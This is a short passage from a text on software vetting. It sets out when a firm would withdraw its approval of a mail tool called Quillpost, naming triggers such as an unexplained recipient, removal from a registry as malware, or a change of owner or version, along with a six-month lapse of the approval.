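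The firm also decides in advance what would reverse the approval. If Quillpost adds a single unexplained recipient or a registry removes it as malware, the firm will stop using the tool at once, replace its credential and check the mail it has sent. If the tool has a new version, a new owner or code that has become unreadable, the firm will review it again before any update. The approval lapses after six months unless the repairs team still needs the tool and the reviewer renews the approval.
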